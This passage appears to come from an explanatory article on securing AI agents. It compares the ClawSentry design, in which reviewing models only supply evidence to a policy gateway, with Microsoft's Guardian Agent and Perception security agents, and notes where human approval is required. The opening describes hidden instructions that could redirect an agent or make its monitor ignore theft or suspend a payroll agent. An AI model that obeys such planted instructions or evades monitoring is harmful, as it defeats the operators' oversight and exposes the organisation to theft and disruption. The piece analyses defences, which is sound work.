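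The main objection is that a monitoring agent has to read material an attacker may have written. If a hidden instruction can redirect the support agent, another might make its monitor ignore the theft or suspend the payroll agent on payday. For this reason, Wang and colleagues argue that a model that reviews actions should have no authority to act. In ClawSentry, the models supply evidence and the gateway applies the operator's policy. An attacker who manipulated a reviewing model could still influence the decision, but could not use the model to run commands or change files.

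Microsoft also plans to put fixed controls around its agents, which may narrow the difference between the two designs. A Guardian Agent that can only choose from a short list of reversible restrictions is much less dangerous than one that can change any permission. The company should let the Guardian Agent slow or suspend other agents without human approval before trusting it to delete accounts or loosen existing restrictions.

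Microsoft has so far released only part of its plan. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, reports that Perception, the company's platform for security agents, became generally available in November with five agents. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* describes four that sort alerts, investigate attacks, write detection rules and supply threat intelligence. The fifth, the Recon Agent, tests defences. Automated procedures can start when an incident meets conditions the customer has set, but the security team must approve high-impact actions.

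Another agent, in public preview, looks for gaps in the protection of employees' accounts. According to Microsoft (2026), it recommends access policies that an administrator must approve, and these start in a report-only mode that blocks nobody. Vulnerability shielding, a preview feature of Microsoft Defender, has more autonomy and applies temporary protections by itself during an attack. But it protects computers with known security flaws, so its performance would be weak evidence of whether software can safely decide when to stop an AI agent.
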